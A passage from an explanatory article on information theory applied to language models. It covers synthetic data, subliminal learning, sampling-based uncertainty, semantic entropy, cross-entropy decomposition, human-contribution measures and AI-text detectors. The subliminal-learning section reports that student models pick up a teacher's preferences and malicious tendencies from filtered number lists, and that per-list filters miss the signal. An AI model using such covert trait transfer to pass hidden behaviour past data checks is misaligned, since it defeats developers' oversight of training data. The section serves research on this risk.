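| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High | Keeps falling |

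Under all three rules, the first row completely determines the last, so the last row adds zero bits of Shannon information. But for a language model, rule 15's output is trivial, rule 30's looks like noise, and rule 54's contains patterns that take a long time to learn. Rules 30 and 54 are almost the same length and take the same amount of computation, so neither the length of a program nor its running time shows whether its output is worth training on. Finzi and colleagues suggest avoiding transformations that are easy to reverse. This isn't enough, because rule 30's output looks like noise even though they believe the rule is hard to reverse.

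High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that data is useful for a particular purpose either. For example, a model can learn the patterns of rule 54 without learning anything about museums.

### Self-improvement and where the claims conflict

Zenil and colleagues argue that models should not be expected to improve just by training on their own output. If a model trains only to reproduce its predecessor's output distribution, perfect training gives the same model again. Imperfect training gives a different model, but not necessarily a better one. To improve, the system needs a criterion for what counts as better. If the same family of models proposes the answers, sets the targets and does the judging, rising scores may only mean that the models' outputs and judgments are becoming more consistent with each other. Models have made proofs, programs and designs very easy to produce, so checking them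 has become the bottleneck.

This claim is narrower than it may sound. Zenil and colleagues accept that a system could improve with little human involvement if it ran experiments or submitted its work to a proof checker. They say that systems such as Fable and Astra already go beyond pure next-token prediction by building and testing explicit models. They also accept that limited computing power affects how much of the available information a system can use, which is close to Finzi and colleagues' position. AlphaZero fits both accounts because all its strategy follows from the rules of chess, which also decide who won each game.

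Li and colleagues argue that synthetic data improves a model only when an outside signal adds information. The word "only" conflicts with epiplexity. Whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime follows from the definition of a prime. If the weights already contain that definition, a proof checker's verdict adds zero bits by Shannon's measure, because someone with unlimited computing power could have worked it out. Yet proof checkers are among Li and colleagues' best examples of useful outside signals. Their criterion can explain this success only if "information" means what a learner with limited computing power can extract, which Shannon's formula doesn't measure.

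With that change, an outside signal may not always be necessary. A model might multiply large numbers correctly by working step by step, then train on the results until it could give the products directly. It would have gained no information by Shannon's measure, but it would be better at multiplication. The automaton experiment doesn't show how much a model can improve this way, because an exact program produced its data. When a model writes its own training text, that text includes any mistakes the model makes.

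There is no conflict for arbitrary facts. A model can't work out whether a museum in Évora opens on Mondays, however much computation it uses, if nothing in its training text or prompt bears on the question.

### Subliminal learning

Synthetic data can also carry information that its makers have tried to remove. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers that the other model generated. They called this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the study in 2026.

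*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Researchers tell a *teacher* model that it loves, say, wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer containing anything except numbers and separators. They then train a *student*, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. In the paper's replication with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before training. After training on 10,000 lists, up to 50.4% did if both training and testing used Qwen's default *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the user's words. When both used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, up to 97.9% did.

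The effect can also involve more serious traits. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that when Cloud and colleagues used teachers that gave malicious answers, the students became more likely to give unethical and dangerous ones. The researchers had already removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that some meaningful references got through the filter. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait.

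A list can look meaningless and still contain a little information. If the instruction raises the teacher's probability of writing 087 from 1% to 1.2%, the KL divergence is 0.00027 bits per number, far too little to notice in one list. But over 10,000 lists of ten numbers, the total is 27 bits. In principle, that is enough for an observer who knows how the model would write under each trait to pick out one trait from over 100 million.

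A toy model with two weights shows how a student can acquire the teacher's preference instead of just learning to write 087 more often. Let the model's preference for owls be w₁ and its tendency to write 087 be w₁ + w₂. A developer gives the teacher a preference for owls by raising w₁ by 1, which also raises its tendency to write 087 by 1. A student with the original weights then trains to match the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each by 0.5. This increases the student's preference for owls, although its training data contained no mention of them. Training a different model, whose tendency to write 087 is w₂ + w₃, on the same numbers would leave its preference for owls unchanged.

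Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for students that start from the teacher's original weights. Write Δ for the teacher's small change in weights and J for the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

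Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. This result doesn't determine how strongly any particular trait will transfer, and it doesn't hold if the student and teacher start from different weights. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

Several follow-ups support the idea that the signal depends on quirks of a particular set of weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a single *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its lists prevented nearly all of the transfer. Steering Qwen2.5 with its own vector for a trait made it better at predicting the lists it had written under that trait,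 but steering OLMo-3 with its own vector for the same trait made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Meta's Llama. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as nines for cats and their nine lives.

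Shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students from the small Pythia family and counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
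| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer occurs without shared weights, but it is usually very weak in this setting. It is stronger when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, a common way to train small models from large ones. With this method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a model. But the full probabilities include those for animal names, and leaving those names out of the training greatly reduced the transfer.

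The effect is also fragile. When Nief and colleagues trained a student with one system prompt and tested it with another, most of the preference for wolves disappeared. They found no transfer when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, and concluded that the effect is an artifact of that method. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so the adapter isn't essential. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of a teacher that prefers owls may have acquired only the concept of owls, which most experiments can't distinguish from a preference.

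Researchers also disagree about which part of the lists carries the signal. Earlier work traced it to rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers, and found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number had come first in a list. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A filter that checks each list separately can't detect a signal in these frequencies, because no individual number is unusual.

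## Measuring random variation by repeating the prompt

A single output doesn't show how easily it could have come out differently. "The museum opened in 1915" reads the same whether the model gives that year a probability of 0.99 or 0.3. Some providers do reveal token probabilities, but these belong to one particular wording and, if the model uses hidden reasoning, to one particular line of reasoning. The practical way to measure random variation is to run the same prompt many times:

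1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings.
2. Draw many outputs, each in a new conversation.
3. Group the outputs that mean the same thing.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.
5. Repeat all this with reworded prompts.

Using the same model version for every run matters because providers change their models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, warns that drift looks like noise but is systematic, so auditors have to test for it. One test is to run a second batch on another day and check whether it differs from the first by more than chance would explain.

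Each answer needs to come from a separate conversation, because an earlier answer would otherwise become part of the prompt for the next. Asking for twenty answers in one message measures something else. Jang and colleagues found that a model can describe a distribution that its separate answers don't follow.

### Twenty answers to one question

Suppose the sister wants to know when the small museum in Évora opened, and the woman runs the question 20 times. No two answers have the same wording, but 12 give 1915, 5 give 1931 and 3 give 1951.

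If every distinct string counts as a separate outcome, each has a share of 1/20, and the entropy is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. If answers with the same year count as one outcome, the shares are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and the entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.15 log₂ 0.15) = 1.35 bits

The other 2.97 bits are variation in how the answers express the year. The two parts add up because of the chain rule:

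H(string) = H(meaning) + H(string | meaning)

We learn little about the model from the figure of 4.32 bits, because it is the highest value that 20 draws can give. A hundred answers, each worded differently, would have given 6.64 bits, while the entropy over years would have stayed near 1.35.

Whether two answers count as the same in meaning depends on what the reader wants to know. If the sister only cares whether the museum opened before 1940, then 1915 and 1931 count as the same answer, and the entropy is 0.61 bits.

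The result also depends on the temperature. If each year is a single token, halving the temperature would lower the entropy from 1.35 to 0.86 bits. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that the fixed temperatures researchers usually choose give misleading shares, often with too much weight on one answer. When they tuned the temperature on questions with known answers, each group's share came closer to how often such groups were correct. This tuning helps warn of likely errors, but measuring how much chance affected the message the sister received requires repeating the prompt at the temperature the woman used.

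### How many draws to take

If an answer has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So if an answer is absent from n draws, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For the 20 draws in the example the limit is about 0.15 (0.14 without the approximation), so the model could still give 1960 more than one time in ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that has a probability of 1%, the woman would need 299 draws.

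The rule applies to one particular missing answer. The total probability of all missing answers can be higher. The estimate that Kalai and colleagues used for birthdays also works for this total. Here it is the share of draws whose meaning appeared only once. In the example, no year appeared only once, so the estimate is zero. If the last three answers had given three different years, it would have been 15%.

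Twenty draws also give only rough estimates of the probabilities. The 60% share for 1915 has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the true probability of 1915 could easily be 45% or 75%. With 100 draws, the standard error would be 5 points.

Entropy has a further problem, which is that small samples tend to miss rare answers and therefore underestimate it. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate that if the probabilities of different meanings fall off with rank in the way that word frequencies do, ten draws will probably miss at least one whenever there are more than four. They adapt a correction that ecologists use for species they haven't yet seen. It first multiplies every observed share p by the estimated coverage C, which is 1 minus the share of draws whose meaning appeared only once. It then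 divides each term of the entropy by the chance that such an answer would show up at all:

H = −Σ Cp log₂(Cp) / [1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ]

Suppose ten draws give four meanings, which appear six, two, one and one times. The uncorrected entropy is 1.57 bits. Two of the ten draws give a meaning that no other draw gives, so C is 0.8, and the corrected entropy is 2.05 bits.

McCabe and colleagues replace C with an estimate based on the total number of meanings. With ten draws, this reduced the squared error for all five models on all four sets of questions. The models had at most 12 billion parameters. They measured the error against an entropy estimated from 100 draws, and that estimate is probably still a little too low.

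Fewer draws may be enough if the aim is only to flag doubtful answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which tests ways of checking a model's answer against other prompts and models, found that ten draws were no better than five for this purpose on three of its models. An answer that changes within five draws is unsettled, even if five draws are too few to tell whether its entropy is 1.3 bits or 1.9.

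### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic entropy* is entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made it widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They used it to find what they call *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

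The method puts two answers in the same group if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second language model checks this, and its input includes the question because "Paris" is not a claim by itself but becomes one as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.

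If token probabilities are available, a group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. Otherwise, it is the group's share of the draws, as in the museum example. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well, so people without access to a model's probabilities lose little.

A test of semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, used ten sampled answers per question on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, while entropy over exact strings scored 0.69. Differences in wording evidently hide much of the variation that accompanies errors.

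Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that writes a person's biography twice may give the same facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a program split each biography into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They drew three new answers to every question and calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This shows which parts of a text could have come out differently. In the two sisters' case, the temple might stay the same in every draw while the museum's opening year varied.

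The program can mistakenly separate answers that agree or merge answers that differ. One of the paper's questions was when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in different groups and treated a consistent answer as a likely confabulation. The entropy in the museum example was 1.35 bits. Under the same rule, it would have risen to 1.90 if four of the twelve answers giving 1915 had said "spring 1915", and wrongly merging 1931 and 1951 would have lowered it from 1.35 to 0.97.

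For short answers, comparing the text can work better than testing for entailment. *Anchor and Check* normally treats short answers as the same only if their text matches after minor clean-up. When it used entailment instead on two sets of trivia questions, every method that relied on agreement between answers detected errors slightly less well, by 1.1 to 2.6 points on a 100-point version of the same score. It also checked 200 pairs of answers that the entailment model had merged, and 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. For a question about a year, extracting the year is probably better.

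Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, instead group answers by the distance between their embeddings. They report only a limited loss in performance and say the groups are easier to inspect. This method may suit long answers better than dates, since two sentences that differ only in a year can have very similar embeddings.

Low semantic entropy doesn't mean an answer is right. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, where models tend to give the same wrong answer every time. In an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a small model's answers to a math question agree on a wrong result, although its internal activations suggest uncertainty.

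A group's share is also not necessarily the model's confidence in that answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that treating it as confidence relies on a usually unstated assumption that sampling frequencies match the model's confidence. They tested this assumption on two-step questions. Supplying the correct answer to the first step makes a question easier, so the share of the most common answer should not fall, but it fell in 31% of cases.

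### Variation that remains at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all random variation, because rounding still varies with the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The outputs, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

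If one response says someone was born in Queens and another says New York City, both can be true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. A program that groups responses by entailment might still separate them, because the first implies the second but not the reverse. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a rounding error too small to change the meaning at one point can still lead to different content later.

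When the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. The change slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that, like batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) can affect a model's answers at temperature 0. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference near the start can change all the reasoning that follows. People who run their own models should therefore keep the hardware fixed as well as the software.

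At ordinary temperatures, rounding adds very little to the variation that sampling already causes. Suppose a rounding difference raises a token's probability from 0.600 to 0.601. With the same random number, the choice changes only if that number falls between 0.600 and 0.601, which happens about once in 1,000 draws. At temperature 0, however, rounding can decide which of two nearly tied tokens appears.

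Someone can measure numerical variation separately by repeating a prompt with the same seed and checking whether the outputs differ. Many services no longer let users fix the seed, so repeated runs on them show only the combined effect of sampling and rounding, which is enough for most purposes.

### The request, its wording and chance

All 20 answers in the museum example came from one wording of the question. Suppose the woman also tries "What year did the museum first welcome visitors?" and then uses both wordings to ask about another museum, in Beja. She runs each of the four prompts 20 times.

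| Museum and wording | 1915 | 1931 | 1951 | 1988 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Évora, "open" | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Évora, "first welcome visitors" | 4 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Beja, "open" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Beja, "first welcome visitors" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| All 80 answers | 16 | 18 | 6 | 40 | 1.73 |

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, divide variation like this into three parts: the user's intent (here, which museum she is asking about), the wording, and whatever remains when both are fixed. For answers that fall into categories, they apply the chain rule twice:

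H(answer) = I(intent; answer) + I(wording; answer | intent) + H(answer | intent, wording)

The last term, the residual, is the average entropy of the four prompts, 0.66 bits. To find the wording term, the woman combines the outputs from the two wordings for each museum. The entropy is then 1.46 bits for Évora and 0 for Beja, an average of 0.73. Subtracting the residual leaves 0.07 bits for wording. The remaining 1 bit, 58% of the total, comes from intent. Wording accounts for 4% and the residual for 38%.

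These shares depend heavily on which questions she includes. If she left out the Beja museum, intent would account for 0%, wording for 10% and the residual for 90%, even though the model and its answers about Évora would be the same.

Like the mutual information in the Portugal example, the intent term doesn't measure how much of the answer came from the prompt rather than the weights. The link between the Beja museum and 1988 comes from the weights, which stay fixed throughout. Separating the two contributions requires comparing the model's probabilities with a second model's.

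Kunievsky and Evans mainly study numerical answers, for which they split the variance instead of the entropy:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | intent]) + E[Var(E[v | wording] | intent)] + E[Var(v | wording)]

Here v is the number in the answer, and each wording belongs to one intent. The first term measures how much the average answer changes when the intent changes, the second measures how much it changes when only the wording changes, and the third measures how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

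They had GPT-4.1 write 24 questions in each of five areas, including transportation and personal finance. All the questions asked for rough estimates, because a question with one obvious answer leaves no variance to divide. They filled in a blank in each question in 12 ways to create different intents. To vary the wording, they translated each question through two other languages and back into English, had GPT-4.1 check that the meaning was unchanged, and kept the ten versions that differed most. They then collected 25 answers per prompt, at temperature 1, from three Llama and two Gemma models, or 1.77 million answers in total.

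On average, intent accounted for about 39% of the variance, wording for 16% and the residual for 46%. A different check in the same paper put wording at 27% and the residual at 34%, so the split between them is rather uncertain. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest Llama models and about 50% in the larger models.

The results differed greatly between questions, which the averages don't show. On a question about bicycles crossing a bridge, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters gave almost the same spread of answers whatever time of day or week the question specified, and the residual was 93%. When Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters estimated how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events, wording accounted for 69%. Some versions of the question produced answers of around 40 hours, while others often produced more than 100.

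In that case the phrasing affected the answer much more than chance did. If the woman had run only her own version many times, she would have got fairly consistent answers and no sign that a slight rewording could have doubled the estimate, so the procedure includes reworded prompts. The sender chooses the wording, so it isn't strictly random variation, but a reader who never sees the prompt can't allow for it either.

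The wording term is easy to overestimate. The average of a few draws differs from the true average by chance, making wordings look more different than they are. If the residual variance is 0.46 and there are five draws per wording, chance adds about 0.46/5 = 0.09 to the apparent effect of wording, so a true share of 0.16 would appear as 0.25. Kunievsky and Evans use a statistical model that corrects for this, and their results hardly change between five and 25 draws per prompt. Without such a correction, they recommend 20 to 30 draws per prompt.

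The same problem affects simpler studies. Matta and colleagues reworded 1,500 factual questions and found that the leading answer's share changed by 0.163 on average, but they used only 16 draws per wording. If the leading answer's true probability were 0.6, its share would differ by about 0.14 on average between two batches of 16 draws from the same prompt, so part of the reported change is probably chance. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording affects whether answers are correct, reports its figure for the effect of wording as an upper bound.

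Rewordings must also keep the question the same. "When was the museum founded?" is not a valid rewording of a question about when the museum opened, because a museum can be founded years before it opens, so the right answer might differ. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires versions of a prompt to share the same task, inserted material and answer format, among other things. When two people checked 200 of Kunievsky and Evans's rewordings, one judged that 95% kept the original meaning and the other 91%. Any change in output caused by the altered meaning of the rest would be miscounted as an effect of wording.

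The grouping has to be consistent across prompts too. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) pools the answers to all versions of a question and groups them once, so that the answer 1915 belongs to the same group wherever it appears.

A residual may be large because the weights lack the fact, because the prompt is open-ended, like a request for a joke, or because the prompt is too vague. *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for an idealized model, the uncertainty about what an answer will mean falls as the prompt includes more information relevant to the task. The paper's experiments support this, although adding irrelevant information can increase the uncertainty. If the museum in Évora moved to a new building in 1931, some of the variation between the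 answers 1915 and 1931 may disappear once the woman says which opening she means.

The split also depends on which feature of the output is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model. Some prompts only changed the phrasing or added spelling mistakes, while others gave an example or told the model to act as a highly creative person.

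| Share of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeated runs of one prompt | 11% | 34% |

The remainder comes mostly from prompts that worked better with some models than with others. The model's share includes the effects of both its weights and the provider's default settings, such as temperature. In the same set of outputs, chance had little effect on the originality of a list of ideas but a large effect on its length.

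## Splitting an output's information with cross-entropy

Repeating a prompt shows how much an answer depends on chance, but it can't separate the contribution of the weights from that of the prompt. Separating them requires a reference model, whose probabilities represent what the reader expected.

In this section, x is the prompt, y is the output, P is the model that generated the output, and R is the reference model (earlier, R was a reward). P(y|x) is the probability that P gave the output after the prompt. R(y|x) is the probability that R gives the same output after the same prompt, and R(y) is the probability it gives the output without the prompt.

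### Deriving the split

Suppose the reference model matches the reader's expectations. A reader who hasn't seen the prompt has a surprisal of −log₂ R(y). Seeing the prompt would change this to −log₂ R(y|x). The difference is what the reader could have got from the prompt alone:

log₂ [R(y|x) / R(y)]

If the reader also learned the generating model's probabilities, the surprisal would change again, to −log₂ P(y|x). This second difference is what the weights add:

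log₂ [P(y|x) / R(y|x)]

What remains, −log₂ P(y|x), is random variation, because even someone who knew the prompt and all the model's probabilities couldn't have predicted the draw. Together, the three parts make up the surprisal the reader started with:

−log₂ R(y) = [−log₂ P(y|x)] + [log₂ P(y|x)/R(y|x)] + [log₂ R(y|x)/R(y)]

The terms on the right are random variation, model-supplied content and prompt-supplied content, in that order.

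The P(y|x) and R(y|x) terms each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The equation therefore holds for any two models that give the output a probability above zero, whatever data they were trained on. How accurately the names of the three terms describe what they measure depends on how well R represents the reader.

Averaged over many outputs for one prompt, the first term is the entropy of the output distribution, the second is the KL divergence of P from R, and their sum is the cross-entropy. The sister's 2 bits in the Portugal example were the cross-entropy for a reader who already had the prompt, with 1.75 bits from chance and 0.25 bits from the model's leanings.

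The second term can be negative for a single output, though not on average. The third can be negative even on average, because a prompt can make the answer less likely under R. Suppose the woman writes that her sister has already seen Évora and wants somewhere new, and the model suggests Évora anyway. If R gives Évora a probability of 1/64 without the prompt and 1/256 with it, the prompt-supplied content is −2 bits. Shannon's mutual information can't be negative, because it averages over prompts and outputs from the same distribution that scores them, whereas here one model writes the output and another scores it.

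### Three answers with 16 bits each

The three answers below are equally surprising to a reader without the prompt. The reference model gives each a probability of 2⁻¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000.

| Answer | P(y given x) | R(y given x) | Random variation | Model-supplied | Prompt-supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capital city | 0.98 | 1/64 | 0.03 | 5.97 | 10 |
| An arbitrary date | 1/365 | 1/365 | 8.51 | 0 | 7.49 |
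| A "random" name | 0.99 | 1/1,024 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 6 |

The first prompt asks for the capital of Burkina Faso, and the model answers "Ouagadougou" 98% of the time. The reader doesn't know the capital, but the question narrows the answer to 64 equally likely cities, which provides 10 bits. The model's weights provide another 5.97 bits by picking out the right city, and chance contributes almost nothing.

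The second prompt is a request for any day of the year. The model assigns every day the same probability, as the reader expects, so its weights add no information. The reader can tell from the prompt that the answer will be a date, and random sampling determines which one.

The third prompt asks for a random first name, and the model gives the same name 99% of the time. The reader thought 1,024 names equally likely. By this calculation, the weights supply 9.99 bits, more than they did for the capital, although the reader has learned only which name the model usually gives and nothing about the world. The equation doesn't distinguish such a habit from knowledge, so telling them apart takes other tests.

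The second term can be negative. The model will occasionally produce a different name. Suppose it gives that name a probability of only 1/10,000, while R still gives it 1/1,024. Random variation is then 13.29 bits, model-supplied content is −3.29 bits and the prompt supplies 6 bits. Model-supplied content is negative because knowing the model's habits would have made this name harder to guess.

### Measuring the human's contribution

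Universities and copyright offices would like to know how much of a text came from the person who used the model. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a ratio:

human contribution = I(x; y) / I(y) = [log₂ P(y|x) − log₂ P(y)] / [−log₂ P(y)]

I(y) is the output's surprisal without the prompt, and I(x; y) is the amount by which the prompt reduces it. Xie and colleagues call I(x; y) mutual information, though it is calculated for one prompt and one output rather than averaged over many.

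Here the same model does all the scoring, so R equals P in the three-part equation. The middle term becomes log₂ 1, which is zero, so the equation attributes no content to the model. Suppose that P, like R, gives "Ouagadougou" a probability of 2⁻¹⁶ without the prompt. The human contribution is then (16 − 0.03)/16, or 99.8%, even though the person who asked didn't know the capital. On the same assumption, the human contribution is 99.9% for the request for a random name and 47% for the request for a date.

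The ratio assigns the whole drop in surprisal to the human, although the drop depends on both the question and the weights. Without the question, the model is unlikely to produce this particular city. The question makes the city nearly certain only because the link is stored in the weights. The ratio assigns the machine only the remainder, I(y|x)/I(y), which is the share due to chance.

When Xie and colleagues had Llama-3 write at temperatures from 0.3 to 0.9, the human contribution generally fell as the temperature rose, which fits this reading. They had expected this, since output at an infinite temperature would not depend on the prompt. The temperature 0 case is more awkward, because the model then has only one possible output for a prompt. If the scoring also uses that temperature, P(y|x) is 1 and the human contribution is 100%, even for a novel generated from its title. Post-training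 that concentrates a model's outputs would also raise the human contribution.

#### How well the ratio ranks texts

The ratio does much better at ranking texts, which is what Xie and colleagues tested it for. They took 2,000 news articles, 2,000 paper abstracts, 2,000 patent abstracts and 2,000 poems, and prepared shorter versions of each. For a news article, these were a summary of about 78 words, a title of nine and a subject of four. They asked models to polish the full text or to write a new one from the summary, the title or the subject (they skipped the subject for poems). They generated five outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. For both Llama-3 and Mixtral, the measured contribution was highest for polishing and fell as the prompt contained less. It also fell when the models had to write a longer text from the same title.

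Three annotators compared 1,500 pairs of examples, each a prompt with its output, and chose the example in each pair with more human contribution. The majority agreed with the ratio in 95.93% of pairs. But Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which excluded the closest cases. Most of the disagreements were in pairs that differed by less than 0.2. Agreement about which example ranks higher also doesn't show that any particular percentage is right. Simply comparing prompt length with output length might have ranked many of these pairs correctly too.

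In one conversation from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, a user pasted in a story premise about a gifted translator and asked for a second-person version. The measured human contribution was 92.86%. In another, a user asked for a 50-word description, in simple English, of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse, and the contribution was 16.14%. Both figures seem reasonable as shares of the wording, but 16% looks low as a share of the idea, because the user invented the animal. Xie and colleagues caution against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality.

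ChatGPT's probabilities weren't available for these conversations, so Llama-3 scored them instead. That changes what the ratio measures. With a separate scoring model R, it becomes

[log₂ R(y|x) − log₂ R(y)] / [−log₂ R(y)]

which is the third term of the three-part equation divided by the total. For the capital city, it is 10/16, or 62.5%, compared with 99.8% when the generating model scored itself. Xie and colleagues present the substitute as a fallback, and find the same order of prompts for every combination of writing and scoring model they tried. For the purpose of separating the prompt from the weights, though, a scoring model that lacks the answer is an improvement on one that has it.

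#### Leaving out the prompt

A teacher with a suspicious essay doesn't have the prompt. For this situation, Xie and colleagues estimate the smallest contribution that could plausibly have led to the text. They assume that, under the unknown prompt, the output's average surprisal per token was no higher than some limit k. If s is the average surprisal per token without any prompt, the minimum contribution is

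1 − k/s

Xie and colleagues generated outputs for 2,500 real prompts and set k to the average surprisal plus one standard deviation, which gave 0.55 for Llama-3 and 0.42 for Mixtral. With Llama-3, a text with an s of 2.2 gets a minimum human contribution of 75%. A text with an s of 0.5 gets −10%, which they interpret to mean that the text needs little or no human input.

This estimate agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs. Since k is fixed, a text's score depends only on s, so the formula ranks texts exactly as their plain surprisal does. The measure of human contribution also functions as a detector, separating human text from AI text on four test sets with scores between 0.96 and 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5.

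### How detectors use cross-entropy

The simplest detectors flag a text as machine-written if a language model assigns it low surprisal. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) uses an example it calls the capybara problem to explain why this fails. GPT-4 was asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply is ordinary given the prompt, but without the prompt, the combination of "capybara" and "astrophysics" is so surprising that a simple detector attributes the text to a human. In terms of the three-part equation, the detector measures the total surprisal, which the strange prompt has inflated.

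Their detector, Binoculars, estimates how much surprise to expect at each point in the text. It uses two related models, A and B, and computes

score = (average surprisal of the text under B) / (average cross-entropy of A's predictions scored by B)

At each position, the denominator measures B's expected surprisal for a token drawn from A. Once "capybara" has appeared, it is in both models' context, so the denominator adjusts to the odd subject. The main tests used the 7-billion-parameter Falcon and its instruction-trained version. Falcon's average surprisal for the capybara text was above the average for human writing, but the Binoculars score was 0.73, well below the 0.901 threshold for classifying a text as human.

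A text sampled token by token from A would score about 1, because its average surprisal under B would be close to the cross-entropy. Texts below the threshold are therefore more predictable than A's own random output. Post-training and low temperatures make a model's text more predictable, which may be why the detector also works on text from models unrelated to Falcon. In Hans and colleagues' tests, it detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones.

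Like Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT (described in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, 2026) compares a text's probability with the probability expected for text from a sampling model, but it uses the difference rather than the ratio. Researchers still use both detectors as baselines. *SPADE* (2026), for example, runs each with three pairs of models.

#### Hidden instructions

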